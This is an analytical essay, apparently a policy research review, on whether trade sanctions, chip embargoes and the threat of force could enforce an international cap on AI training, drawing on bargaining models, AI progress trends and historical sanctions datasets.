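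Tan considers two ways to close the suicide region. The first is a penalty on the deploying state alone, which would have to reach 2*D*, or 2,000 in this example, against a prize of 50. A trade sanction that large is hard to imagine. The second is to guarantee the other side a share of the prize. By Tan's formulas, about 48% would be enough with these numbers. A Sender that offered to share the benefits of AI might change a Target's decision more cheaply than one that threatened the Target's exports, if the Target believed the offer.

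### Is enforcement needed at all?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that governments that understood the situation would hardly need to punish anyone. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They draw three conclusions from these assumptions. First, rivals would have reason to attack a project about to put them at its owner's mercy. Second, a system able to defeat every army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control, and a jump in ability fast enough to be decisive would leave little time to learn how to control it. Third, the few people in charge of the system would hold the same advantage over their own country's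 institutions.

If all of this is true, a state does better when nobody builds than when it builds alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A lone violator gets 2 and the state it deceives gets 0. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where cheating is better whatever the other side does, a state here wants to race only if it expects the other to race. Let *p* be the probability that the other side complies. Holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9. Even poor verification could therefore be good enough. Katzke and Futerman add that fear of war "may be enforcement enough".

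In this section's example, suppose a government thinks a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Cheating on the agreement leaves it 10 units worse off than complying if the other side complies, but 90 units better off if the other side also cheats. It should therefore cheat whenever it thinks the other side is more than 10% likely to cheat. At a 30% risk, it would lose 230 units by cheating alone and gain 70 by joining a race, so it should comply unless it thinks the other side is more than about 77% likely to cheat. Governments that think catastrophe is more likely can therefore keep an agreement with less trust in each other.

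Katzke and Futerman's own counterexample fits this. Suppose the United States thought it had a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one, and a 20% chance that China would build one if the United States didn't. If it considered both outcomes equally bad, it would build one. Verification would change that decision only if it lowered the estimated chance of China building one to below 10%. They think that is feasible because training a superintelligence would probably take very large data centres, which satellites can see.

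Katzke and Futerman don't expect any realistic commitment between states to change the payoffs when survival is at stake. If they are right, a trade penalty won't stop a government that believes it will be destroyed unless it builds advanced AI. The war that is supposed to make enforcement unnecessary is itself a form of enforcement, and it would hurt the enforcing states more than sanctions would. A Target that doubts its rivals would accept a recession to stop it has little reason to think they would risk a war.

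### Would frightened leaders pay?

Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more modest argument in *The Closing Window*. The paper describes an agreement that caps training compute and lists the ways governments could lose the ability to impose it, including a lack of credible enforcement. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would also be worried enough to act against others who didn't, though he concedes that they might not commit to military force. This is plausible because a government that gives up a profitable technology to avoid a disaster wastes its sacrifice if it lets someone else cause the disaster.

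But a government may see enough risk to hold back without seeing enough to pay for sanctions. It holds back for its own sake once it puts the risk above 1/11, since building would then harm it on balance. It pays for sanctions only if its own contribution makes enough difference. Suppose the Sender is a coalition of ten equal states, and each state that joins the sanctions raises the chance of compliance by four percentage points at a cost to itself of 12. At a risk of 10%, each has Stakes of 190 and gains only 7.6 by joining (0.04 × 190), so it stays out, even though its participation would gain the ten states 76 in total. Nobody can exclude the states that stay out from the benefit, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes of protection against existential risk in general. A single state would join only if its Stakes were at least 300, which requires a risk of about 22%.

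In this example, leaders who put the risk between 9% and 22% would restrain themselves but leave enforcement to others. A coalition can narrow this gap by agreeing in advance that either all members join or none do, by compensating those who lose most, or by staying small. If two members had all the leverage, each would make a larger difference and have fewer others to rely on. That favours a coalition of chip producers over one of every signatory.

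Barnett's argument also assumes that the leaders who joined the agreement are still in office and still think as they did. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. Models of signalling usually treat a government's intentions as fixed, but leaders are replaced or change their minds. Patell and Guest discuss the problem in relation to American promises not to use AI to destroy rivals, and it applies equally to promises to punish violations. Finke expects governments' assessment of AI to change faster than their views on most other policies. US policy on AI has already changed once. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

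A government that has changed its mind may not need to break the agreement. Finke proposes letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken so far. States may refuse to sign without an exit of this kind. But a Sender would find it harder to justify sanctions against a state that had left legally, and a Target that planned to build could use the clause instead of cheating.

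A violation is evidence about the violator. Katzke, Futerman and Barnett reason about leaders who accept the danger. A government that accepts it and trusts the others has no motive to cheat, so one that cheats either isn't very afraid or suspects that others are cheating. If it mostly sees a prize, the Sender needs to impose a loss or cut off supplies. A frightened government that expects to be cheated gains 90 by racing at a 10% risk, so it will ignore any sanctions that impose a smaller loss. Inspections that convinced it nobody else was building would remove its reason to continue. The Sender would therefore benefit from finding out which kind of violator it faces before imposing sanctions, although the Target has a strong incentive to claim that it was only afraid.

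### States that are behind, and what they know

So far fear has depended on beliefs alone, but a state's position in the race also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15%, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and in a catastrophe both states lose *C*. The other variables are the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, and uncertainty about whether and how the technology can be built.

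Their formulas show how much the two states' thresholds for pausing can differ. In a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, where the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning if both choose the same policy, the frontrunner pauses even against a racing laggard once *C* is about 1. The laggard doesn't pause until *C* is about 3.7, even if the frontrunner has already paused. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This looks much like a frightened Sender facing a Target that sees a prize, except that both states consider the catastrophe equally bad and the laggard takes the risk because it gains more from speed. Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs to future work, so their model doesn't cover a laggard that is also less afraid, which would presumably be even harder to stop.

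Two changes would lower the *C* at which the laggard pauses. If the winner's advantage were 0.7 instead of 1, so that the loser kept some of the benefits, the laggard would pause at a *C* of about 2.3. Doubling the uncertainty, with the same lead, would lower *C* to about 1.6. Confidence that superintelligence is achievable and that the winner takes everything is the worst combination for an agreement, and it is close to what believers in dominance say about AI.

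In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner then faces the risk it has chosen. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model's "enmity" term, which is how much a competitor minds a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A competitor with little enmity would rather lose than see a disaster, so it gives up less safety. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that competitors who know more about each other's progress can take more risks, because cutting corners helps most when the race is close.

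This seems to conflict with the proposed solution to the trust dilemma, in which governments monitor each other. The two results are compatible if inspectors report whether anyone is running a prohibited training project but not how capable each country's AI is. Katzke and Futerman favour a similar limit, though their reason is that states reject inspections that expose military secrets.

### If a short violation could be decisive

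Inspections also have to come in time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies agreements built on AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has been used for. In a verification-only agreement, the chips report their use and governments respond to violations. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block prohibited work until the participating states approve a change to the rules.

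Their model sets the value of a kept agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Once one side cheats, the other abandons the agreement too and both race. Let *W* be the value of winning, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first to cheat wins. Neither side gains by cheating if

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1

Aarne and Petrie think a *W* of 1.5 and a *d* of 10% are reasonable. Cheating is then worthwhile only if *q* is above 74%, which seems unlikely if the other side finds out quickly. With a *W* of 2, the threshold falls to about 56%. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, and that a milder view of defeat would make cheating more tempting when the risk of catastrophe is low.

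Verification protects the agreement by keeping *q* near one half, because the injured side can start its own race at once. But if a few hours or days of prohibited work could produce a decisive advantage, *q* would be close to 1. The left side of the condition would then be 1.35, and each government would want to cheat before the other did. Only a risk of catastrophe above one third would deter them both. (Aarne and Petrie's appendix gives this cut-off as 1/*W*, or two thirds, but their own condition implies 1 − 1/*W*.) Aarne and Petrie don't find such a fast victory plausible at present, and they expect verification-only agreements to be more stable overall than rulesets. Under a ruleset, a state that secretly learned to bypass the rules on its chips could get far ahead while the others' chips were still blocked from running.

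Sanctions could in principle bring 1.35 below 1, but they would have to take away more than 0.35. That is over a third of everything the violator values in a world where the agreement holds, and many times the 5% of output that Germany would lose from a sudden end to trade with China. The violator would also expect the sanctions to last only until it won, since a state with a decisive advantage could make the others lift them.

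## Models with a clock: slow sanctions and fast AI progress

A violator that expects a decisive advantage within a year can ignore sanctions that need three years to hurt. The bargaining models so far have left out time. In a model that includes it, the Sender also has to choose when to impose sanctions, and a delay can make the same sanctions worthless.

### Why a rising state can't buy peace

A power shift is a change in relative strength that one side expects and fears. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a power shift can lead two states to fight, even when both know that a deal would leave them better off, because the rising state can't bind itself to the deal. It would promise its rival generous terms later in return for peace now, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it was stronger. The rival foresees this and acts while it still has the advantage.

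In Powell's model, two states share benefits worth 1 each year, such as the income from a territory. Either can fight to lock in a share, but fighting destroys part of the total. *B* is the present value of this year's and all later benefits, and *δ* is the weight both states give to next year's benefits relative to this year's. State 1 is the rising state. By fighting in year *t*, state 1 can secure *M*₁(*t*) and state 2 can secure *M*₂(*t*).

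To prevent an attack, state 1 must offer state 2 at least *M*₂(*t*). It can hand over all of this year's benefits. From later years it can credibly offer only *B* − *M*₁(*t*+1), because next year it will be able to take *M*₁(*t*+1) by force and won't settle for less. State 2 therefore attacks if

*M*₂(*t*) > 1 + *δ*[*B* − *M*₁(*t*+1)]

Since 1 + *δB* equals *B*, this is the same as Powell's condition:

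*δM*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

The left side is how much state 1 gains in strength in a year, and the right side is what a war would waste. The states fight when the gain is larger than the waste.

Suppose *δ* is 0.95, so that *B* is 20, and a war destroys a fifth of that, leaving 16. State 1 has a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 70% chance next year. War today is worth 4.8 to state 1 and 11.2 to state 2, and war next year would be worth 11.2 to state 1. The left side of the condition is 0.95 × 11.2 − 4.8 = 5.84, which exceeds the right side, 4, so state 2 attacks. The best offer state 1 can credibly make is worth only 9.36 to state 2, less than the 11.2 it expects from fighting. If state 1's chance rose only to 50%, that offer would be worth 12.4 and state 2 would not attack.

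For very patient states, the condition becomes *Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *Δ* is the rise in state 1's chance of winning and *d* is the share that war destroys. If *d* is 0.2, *Δ* must exceed 25 percentage points.

A slower rise of the same size can be harmless. Suppose state 1 takes several years to get from 30% to 70% and gives up all the benefits until then. State 2 gets all the benefits during those years and 44% afterwards.

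| Years the rise takes | Value of peace to state 2 | Value of attacking now | State 2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 11.2 | Attack |
| 3 | 10.4 | 11.2 | Attack |
| 5 | 11.3 | 11.2 | Peace |
| 8 | 12.6 | 11.2 | Peace |

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare", so ordinary growth seldom creates this problem. A government that holds the dominance belief thinks AI is an exception.

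Powell also considers disputes over sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights. If each small concession adds only a little strength, the states can settle step by step without fighting. A peaceful settlement becomes impossible when one concession produces a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*), which is again 25 points when *d* is 0.2. Letting a violator finish a prohibited training run also concedes a source of strength. This looks more dangerous to the Sender if it expects AI ability to turn into power all at once rather than gradually.

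### Sanctions that slow the rise

A declining state threatened by the speed of a rival's rise can try to slow it. McCormack and Pascoe (2017) argue in *Sanctions and Preventive War* that sanctions can make a power shift more gradual when it would otherwise lead to preventive force, an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. According to *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the article, the model assumes that sanctions reduce consumption in both countries and shift military power towards the state imposing them.

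The argument then runs as follows:

1. The Sender expects the Target to become much stronger and can't rely on its promises, so it would rather fight now than wait.
2. Sanctions cost the Sender some consumption, but they also hold back the Target's military growth.
3. If the remaining shift is small or slow enough, the Target can again offer terms that the Sender prefers to war.
4. The Sender lives with the sanctions and the terms, and nobody attacks.

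As a rough estimate from the table above, if sanctions stretched a one-year rise to eight years, peace would be worth 12.6 to the Sender, 1.4 more than war. That gain would justify giving up about a fifth of the disputed benefits in each of the eight years. A Sender whose alternative is war should therefore have a high Cost tolerance for denial even if it expects no concessions from the Target.

Sanctions of the wrong strength can make war more likely. If they are too weak, the Target still gains power fast enough that the Sender is better off attacking, as in the table when its rise takes three years instead of one. If they are too destructive, the Target may arm in a hurry or attack before they take hold. Severe sanctions are themselves a shift in power, so Powell's condition applies to them too. Suppose the two states are evenly matched and sanctions would cut the Target's chance of winning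 from 50% to 15% within a year. With the numbers used above, fighting now is worth 8 to the Target and the best offer it could believe is worth about 7.1, so it fights. The equivalent for a state violating an AI agreement would be to put every chip it owns into finishing the prohibited model before supplies run short.

McCormack and Pascoe discuss two cases in which the Sender wanted to destroy an adversary's military capability. One is the US embargo on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran's defence budget and armed forces had grown greatly beforehand, but its equipment was Western and needed Western parts. According to Peace Science Digest, only 12 of its 500 helicopters were operational by the end of the war. It had received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war and less than a quarter of the aircraft it had budgeted for. The embargo was severe enough to weaken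 Iran but not so severe that Iran attacked to escape it. Years of combat also wear out helicopters, so the embargo can't explain the whole loss of the helicopter fleet.

McCormack and Pascoe conclude that sanctions should be judged against what would have happened without them. A Sender that ends up worse off than it started has still gained if it would otherwise have lost more. This standard is fair, but it is also convenient, since nobody can observe the alternative. If an AI violator kept advancing at half its former speed, the sanctions might count as a success, but a government would struggle to show its voters that the speed had halved.

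Some economists doubt that sanctions can work like this. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions*, say one cannot imagine sanctions materially forcing the outcome of a dispute except by influencing bargaining. They model two governments that interact over two periods. Each divides its resources between consumption and preparation for economic warfare, such as stockpiling or finding other suppliers, and then either bargains or uses sanctions.

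In the second and last period, neither government uses sanctions, because a bargain gives both more. In the first period, a government may use sanctions to improve its position in the second. If a lead in AI is decisive, the period in which someone wins it is the last one, so sanctions make sense only before then. The chip supply chain may be an exception to the claim that a bargain gives both governments more, since a state without chips can't train large models however well it negotiates.

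### How long sanctions take

The largest record of past cases is the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose fourth release contains 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) counts about 600 programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier. If the two counts are comparable, nearly two in five of the sanctions since 1950 were still in force in 2023, though many of those were recent.

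*The Termination of International Sanctions*, from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA), describes a smaller dataset on how sanctions end, covering almost 400 cases that began between 1990 and 2018. Senders had lifted over 74% of them by 2018, but less than a third of all cases ended with the target's full compliance. The Loop's *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them* describes the lifting of sanctions as statistically rare, which seems to conflict with GIGA's figures, but its evidence is a widening gap between the number of sanctions in force and the number of new ones. That gap can widen even if governments lift many sanctions, as long as they impose new ones faster.

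These counts don't show how long an average Target takes to give in, but individual cases can be very slow. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran did not accept the agreement limiting it until July 2015.

Imposing sanctions also takes time. Montes, who studies financial sanctions on individual firms and people, notes that governments add names to sanctions lists gradually. Researchers who assume that everyone on a list was sanctioned from the start of a conflict are wrong by three years on average. An AI agreement could shorten this delay if its members prepared the lists and legal orders in advance.

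### How fast AI improves

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimates that such horizons double every 4.2 months at an 80% success rate. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts the doubling at "roughly every four months".

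Other periods and methods give different speeds. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over the full series since 2019. Small differences in doubling time become very large over two years:

| Doubling time | Rise in 6 months | Rise in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.9-fold | 13-fold |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 64-fold |
| 89 days | 4.1-fold | about 295-fold |

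At four months per doubling, a government that imposed sanctions six months after a violation would face a model whose horizon was almost three times as long as at the start. If the sanctions took two years to work, the horizon would have grown from 16 hours to about 1,000, or roughly half a year of full-time work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that level. The test therefore couldn't confirm a 64-fold rise, and the trend might change long before then. A longer time horizon is also not the same as the *Δ* in Powell's condition. A model that can do half a year's work on its own would surely matter to an army or an economy, but no measurement converts hours of software work into chances of winning a war.

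### Why a violator without new chips would go slower

The four-month trend describes the world's best models, whose developers buy more chips every year. A violator that can't buy any has to divide the chips it has between training, research experiments and paying customers, and those chips fail over time.

A violator's AI would still improve without new chips, because researchers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the lowest rate, the violator's existing chips could do in two years what would take nine times as many today. If, for illustration, extra hardware accounted for half of the doublings in AI's time horizon, a violator without new chips would manage three doublings in 24 months instead of six, and its time horizon would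 rise 8-fold instead of 64-fold.

Some sanctions take effect almost at once and others only after years:

| Measure | When the Target feels it | What it still has |
|---|---|---|
| Closing its accounts with foreign cloud providers | Within hours or days | Its own data centres |
| Stopping deliveries of new AI chips | At the next delivery | Every chip already installed, and its stockpile |
| Withholding spare parts and repairs for chipmaking machines | As machines break down | Older machines and home-made parts |
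| Tariffs, bans on its exports, frozen assets | Over months or years, through lost income | Its whole AI programme, if the state keeps funding it |

The first three measures work by denial and the last by coercion, which takes longest.

The value of an embargo on new chips depends mostly on how many chips the Target already has. If the prohibited model needs 100,000 chips and the Target owns 30,000, the embargo might delay the model for years. If the Target owns 150,000, the embargo affects only later models. A violator can prepare for an embargo by buying early, and states that expect a global ban have a reason to stockpile. Barnett expects that governments could track new chips much more easily than those that developers have already bought, because only a few factories make chips.

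### A trained model can't be given back

When sanctions aim to reverse something, the Target must be able to undo it and show that it has. Iraq could have withdrawn from Kuwait in 1990, and other states would have seen its army leave. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. The largest openly available models fit on an ordinary hard drive, since they take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett.

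Training produces many copies of a model because developers run it on many chips at once and save its state frequently. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole process wouldn't prove that every copy had been deleted, because someone, most easily the developer itself, might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips while they run. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, which means that a Target that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it.

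This especially weakens coercion, because a Sender that can't confirm the deletion has a reason to keep its sanctions in place. The Target expects this, so it may as well keep the model. A coalition could avoid this problem by accepting that the model will continue to exist and demanding something inspectors can check, such as access to data centres or an end to further training.

Containing an existing model is also much harder than preventing its training. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An embargo that would have stopped the training run would barely affect a state that wants to run a few copies. It would still limit a state that wanted to run millions, and it could delay the next model. But Barnett warns that a model able to do AI research could produce rapid progress without a large training run. And the violator's model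 doesn't become outdated as long as everyone else obeys the cap.

If the danger lasts as long as the model does, the cost of containing it may too. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a state can deter its rival but finds that doing so for ever costs more than fighting. His example is President Dwight Eisenhower, who worried in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or some form of dictatorship. With *δ* at 0.95, a permanent loss of 1.5% of output, the lasting cost estimated for Germany after a break with China, is equivalent to losing 30% of one year's output. A Sender facing such a permanent loss might come to prefer sabotage or an attack.

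### When paying is worthwhile

Time pressure affects Cost tolerance by changing the chance of success. Suppose compliance is worth 100 to the Sender, but only if it comes before the prohibited model is ready. Under steady pressure, the Target has a 40% chance of complying within 24 months, and in each month that it hasn't yet complied, it is equally likely to do so.

| Months until the model is ready | Chance that the Target complies in time | Sender's Cost tolerance |
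|---|---|---|
| 24 | 40% | 40 |
| 12 | 23% | 23 |
| 6 | 12% | 12 |
| 3 | 6% | 6 |

If the sanctions cost 30, the Sender should impose them only when at least 17 months remain. Three-month sanctions would cost less than 24-month sanctions, but probably more than an eighth as much. In the German estimate, the initial loss was more than three times the long-run loss, so the Sender pays most at the beginning, when the Target has hardly felt any effect.

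Denial gives sanctions more time to work. If losing new chips and cloud access halves the violator's speed, 12 months of remaining work take 24, and the Sender's Cost tolerance rises from 23 to 40. Sanctions with a Cost of 30 are then worth imposing until about eight and a half months before completion at the violator's original speed, instead of 17. A Sender would therefore do best to cut off chips and cloud access immediately while slower economic pressure builds.

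The belief that AI is moving fast can therefore push a government toward sanctions or away from them. If it thinks the violator still needs two years, it has a reason to accept heavy losses now. If it thinks the violator needs only three months, sanctions look futile, and racing or force looks better. Barnett adds that nobody can currently say where the point of no return lies, and that governments may recognise it only after passing it. Sanctions would also achieve the most early, when a Sender has the least evidence of danger. Its voters would have to accept shortages and higher prices before the prohibited model had done any harm.

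## What the statistics on past sanctions show

The models in the last three sections used made-up probabilities. Researchers have also catalogued hundreds of real sanctions and recorded how each one ended. Their estimates of the success rate range from about 5% to about 40%, largely because they define success differently.

### The databases

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, whose cases Drezner used, examined 204 cases from 1914 to 2000 in the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the Sender got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted a product of 9 or more as a success, so a partial result that sanctions helped bring about was enough. By this standard, 70 cases (34%) succeeded.

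In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape rechecked an earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which counted sanctions as successful in 40 of 115 cases. He accepted five of those successes and argued that military force had decided 18 of the others.

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset (TIES) also includes threats that nobody carried out. It originally covered 1971 to 2000, and *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) extended it to 1945–2005. The original period has 888 cases. The Sender only made a threat in 359 of them, imposed sanctions without a threat in 229, and did both in 300.

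The Global Sanctions Data Base is the largest of the three, with 1,547 cases. Yalcin and colleagues publish one version that lists cases and another that lists pairs of countries. A UN embargo is one entry in the first version and well over a hundred in the second, so a success rate also depends on which version a researcher uses.

Political scientist Dursun Peksen summarised the research in *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (CNAS, 2019). He puts the consensus success rate at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions, counting any meaningful change in the target's behaviour as success, and at about 20% for most targeted sanctions, such as bans on selling luxury goods.

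### Modest and major demands

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott also sorted their cases by what the Sender wanted:

| Sender's goal | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A modest policy change | 43 | 51% |
| A change of regime, or democratisation | 80 | 31% |
| Weakening the Target's military | 29 | 31% |
| Another major policy change | 33 | 30% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 21% |

The combined success rate for the four major goals is 30%. The lowest rate is based on only four successes, so it could easily be a few points too low or too high. CNAS reports the same pattern and adds that autocracies resist more than democracies. Sanctions that aim to remove a leader can also backfire, because an insecure government may respond with more repression.

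If the Target's leaders hold the dominance belief, they would see a demand that one company delete one AI model as a demand to give up their country's future military strength. The demand would then belong in a different row of the table than its modest wording suggests.

### When the issue matters more to the Sender

The type of demand is only a rough guide to Stakes. Ang and Peksen (2007), in *When do economic sanctions work?*, tried to measure how important the dispute was to each side. Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, a doctoral dissertation, describes their study of 99 cases and adopts their general scheme for grading importance to the Target by subject:

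- **Low:** trade practices, the environment, human rights, drug trafficking.
- **Moderate:** political influence, economic reform, the release of people or property, strategic materials, alliances, support for non-state groups.
- **High:** the survival of the regime, territory, weapons proliferation, military behaviour.

Ang and Peksen found that sanctions succeeded more often when the Sender considered the issue more important. The issue's importance to the Target made no significant difference on its own, but sanctions also succeeded more often when the issue mattered more to the Sender than to the Target. Ang and Peksen call the effects of the issue's importance to the Sender and of this gap "significant and dramatic".

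The gap result is weaker evidence than it looks. The gap is calculated partly from the Sender's grade, so it would correlate with success even if the Target's grade had no effect. On a three-point scale, for example, the Sender can be two points ahead only if its own grade is the highest. Ang and Peksen's results therefore do not show what happens when both sides' Stakes rise equally. If the gap matters, the chance of success stays the same, and if only the Sender's Stakes matter, it goes up.

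Either answer is better for the Sender than the bargaining example, in which tripling both sides' Stakes cut the chance of compliance from 40% to 13%. Either could still be consistent with that example if Senders with higher Stakes impose harsher sanctions, which would keep the chance of compliance up but cost those Senders more. The grades may also be too crude to detect the Target's Stakes. They describe subjects rather than governments, so every territorial dispute is graded as equally vital to every Target. An AI training cap could go under trade practices, strategic materials or weapons proliferation, depending on who coded it.

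### Who threatens, who yields and who goes ahead

Venteicher sorts disputes by how much the issue matters to each side, and derives the likely outcomes from a model in which the Sender can threaten, then sanction, then use force:

| | Matters little to the Target | Matters greatly to the Target |
|---|---|---|
| **Matters little to the Sender** | Nothing happens, or a cheap threat | Nothing happens, or the Sender threatens and backs down |
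| **Matters greatly to the Sender** | The Target yields to the threat or the sanctions | Threat and sanctions are likely, armed conflict is possible |

To test this he needed a measure of how much the Sender cared. He used a TIES grade for how firmly it had committed itself. A statement that sanctions are under consideration is weak, and a statement that they will definitely follow is strong. Outcomes are known for 554 threats, and his counts give these rates:

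| Sender's commitment | Threats | Target yielded | Sender backed down | Sender imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 99 | 4% | 67% | 29% |
| Moderate | 244 | 20% | 17% | 63% |
| Strong | 211 | 39% | 5% | 56% |

When targets defied the threat, sanctions followed in 31% of cases where the commitment was weak, 78% where it was moderate and 92% where it was strong. So governments that commit firmly usually impose the sanctions. But the grade is based on what governments say, and a government may speak firmly because it expects an easy win rather than because it cares a great deal.

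Sanctions were also imposed more often when the issue mattered more to the Target. In a regression on threats from 1990 to 2000, each step up in importance to the Target multiplied the odds of sanctions by about 1.6, although the result is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Venteicher's coefficient implies that going from low to moderate importance would raise the predicted probability of sanctions from 20% to about 29%, not to the 64% he reports. Even the smaller effect fits Drezner's point that Targets ready to concede do so under threat.

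### What the Sender pays

In the same regressions, the Sender's expected cost had no detectable effect on whether it carried out its threat. TIES grades that cost as minor, major or severe, and the correlation between this grade and the Sender's commitment was only 0.11.

Venteicher argues that Senders design their sanctions to be cheap, however strongly they feel, which explains this more convincingly than the idea that governments don't care about the cost. Some of the sanctions in Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's data even left the Sender better off, as cutting foreign aid can. A government that always finds a cheap option never reveals its Cost tolerance, so these data can't show what it would do if every useful option were expensive. They are even weaker evidence of how long a Sender will keep paying.

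Venteicher cites a 2007 argument by David Lektzian and Christopher Sprecher that Targets see low-cost sanctions as a sign of weak resolve and stand firm, while democratic leaders who have publicly committed themselves can't easily back down. Their analysis of sanctions from 1948 to 1998 linked this combination to military conflict. Venteicher objects that Targets know every Sender tries to keep its own costs low, so they learn little from a low-cost sanction. If Lektzian and Sprecher are right, a Sender that accepted a visible loss over an AI violation would gain some credibility.

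### From sanctions to armed force

Venteicher's model has a surprising implication for disputes that both sides rate highly. Let *g* be the trade the Sender loses through sanctions, *c* its cost of fighting, *a* the damage to its reputation if it backs down, and *p* its chance of winning. Against a Target that won't yield, the Sender imposes sanctions only if the issue is worth more to it than

(*g* + *c* − *a*) / *p*

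Once the sanctions are in place, the lost trade is a sunk cost, and the Sender uses force if the issue is worth more than

(*c* − *a*) / *p*

With *g* at 10, *c* at 30, *a* at 6 and *p* at 0.6, these thresholds are about 57 and 40, so a Sender that cares enough to sanction a determined Target also cares enough to fight it. If the Target has nuclear weapons and *c* is 1,000, the threshold for sanctions rises to about 1,670, and most Senders would do nothing.

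The result depends on the assumptions that the Sender can't simply keep its sanctions in place for years and that it gains nothing from the sanctions themselves. Venteicher allows that a Sender unwilling to fight might still impose sanctions that cost it nothing or bring a net gain. Denial could bring such a gain.

He then counted how often a militarised dispute between the same two countries followed within a year of sanctions. Such disputes range from a verbal threat of force to war. One followed 183 of the 639 sanctions, or 29%. The rate was 22% when the Sender had threatened sanctions first and 36% when it hadn't. Of the disputes that followed threatened sanctions, none came after a weak threat, 27 after a moderate one and 46 after a strong one.

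The share of sanctions that led to a militarised dispute fell from 47% between 1971 and 1989 to 21% between 1990 and 2000, after the Cold War. But the share of militarised disputes that were preceded by sanctions rose from 10% to 40%. Governments were also using sanctions much more often in the later period.

In Venteicher's regressions for 1990 to 2000, the odds of a militarised dispute were about 30% higher after sanctions, and almost three times as high when the United States imposed them. These increases are from a low base, since fewer than 1% of the pairs of countries he studied had such a dispute in a given year. The coefficient on distance, one of the control variables, also looks wrong. It is positive, which would mean that countries farther apart clash more often, although he says the controls behave as expected.

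The larger problem is that he treats the sanctions themselves as evidence that the Sender cared. Serious disputes lead to both sanctions and threats of force, so his results can't show whether sanctions made force more likely or merely came before it.

### What the records leave out

Researchers rate a dispute's importance years later, when they know how it ended, so a dispute that led to war looks more important than one a government quietly dropped. The ratings aren't based on asking leaders beforehand what losses they would accept.

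Outcomes are also missing for about half of the 888 TIES cases. Most of these are cases in which the Sender imposed sanctions, the cases that matter most for enforcement.

Successful threats are easy to miss. News coverage is a main source for TIES, and a threat made in private, like the American threats to South Korea over its nuclear programme, may succeed without being reported. An AI agreement that every state obeyed for fear of sanctions would add no cases to the data.

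Sanctions that backfire cause a different error. In *When Do Imposed Economic Sanctions Work?* (2019), Peksen points out that researchers count a sanction that made matters worse the same as one that changed nothing. If a Target responded to a chip embargo by doubling its AI budget, they would record the embargo as an ordinary failure.

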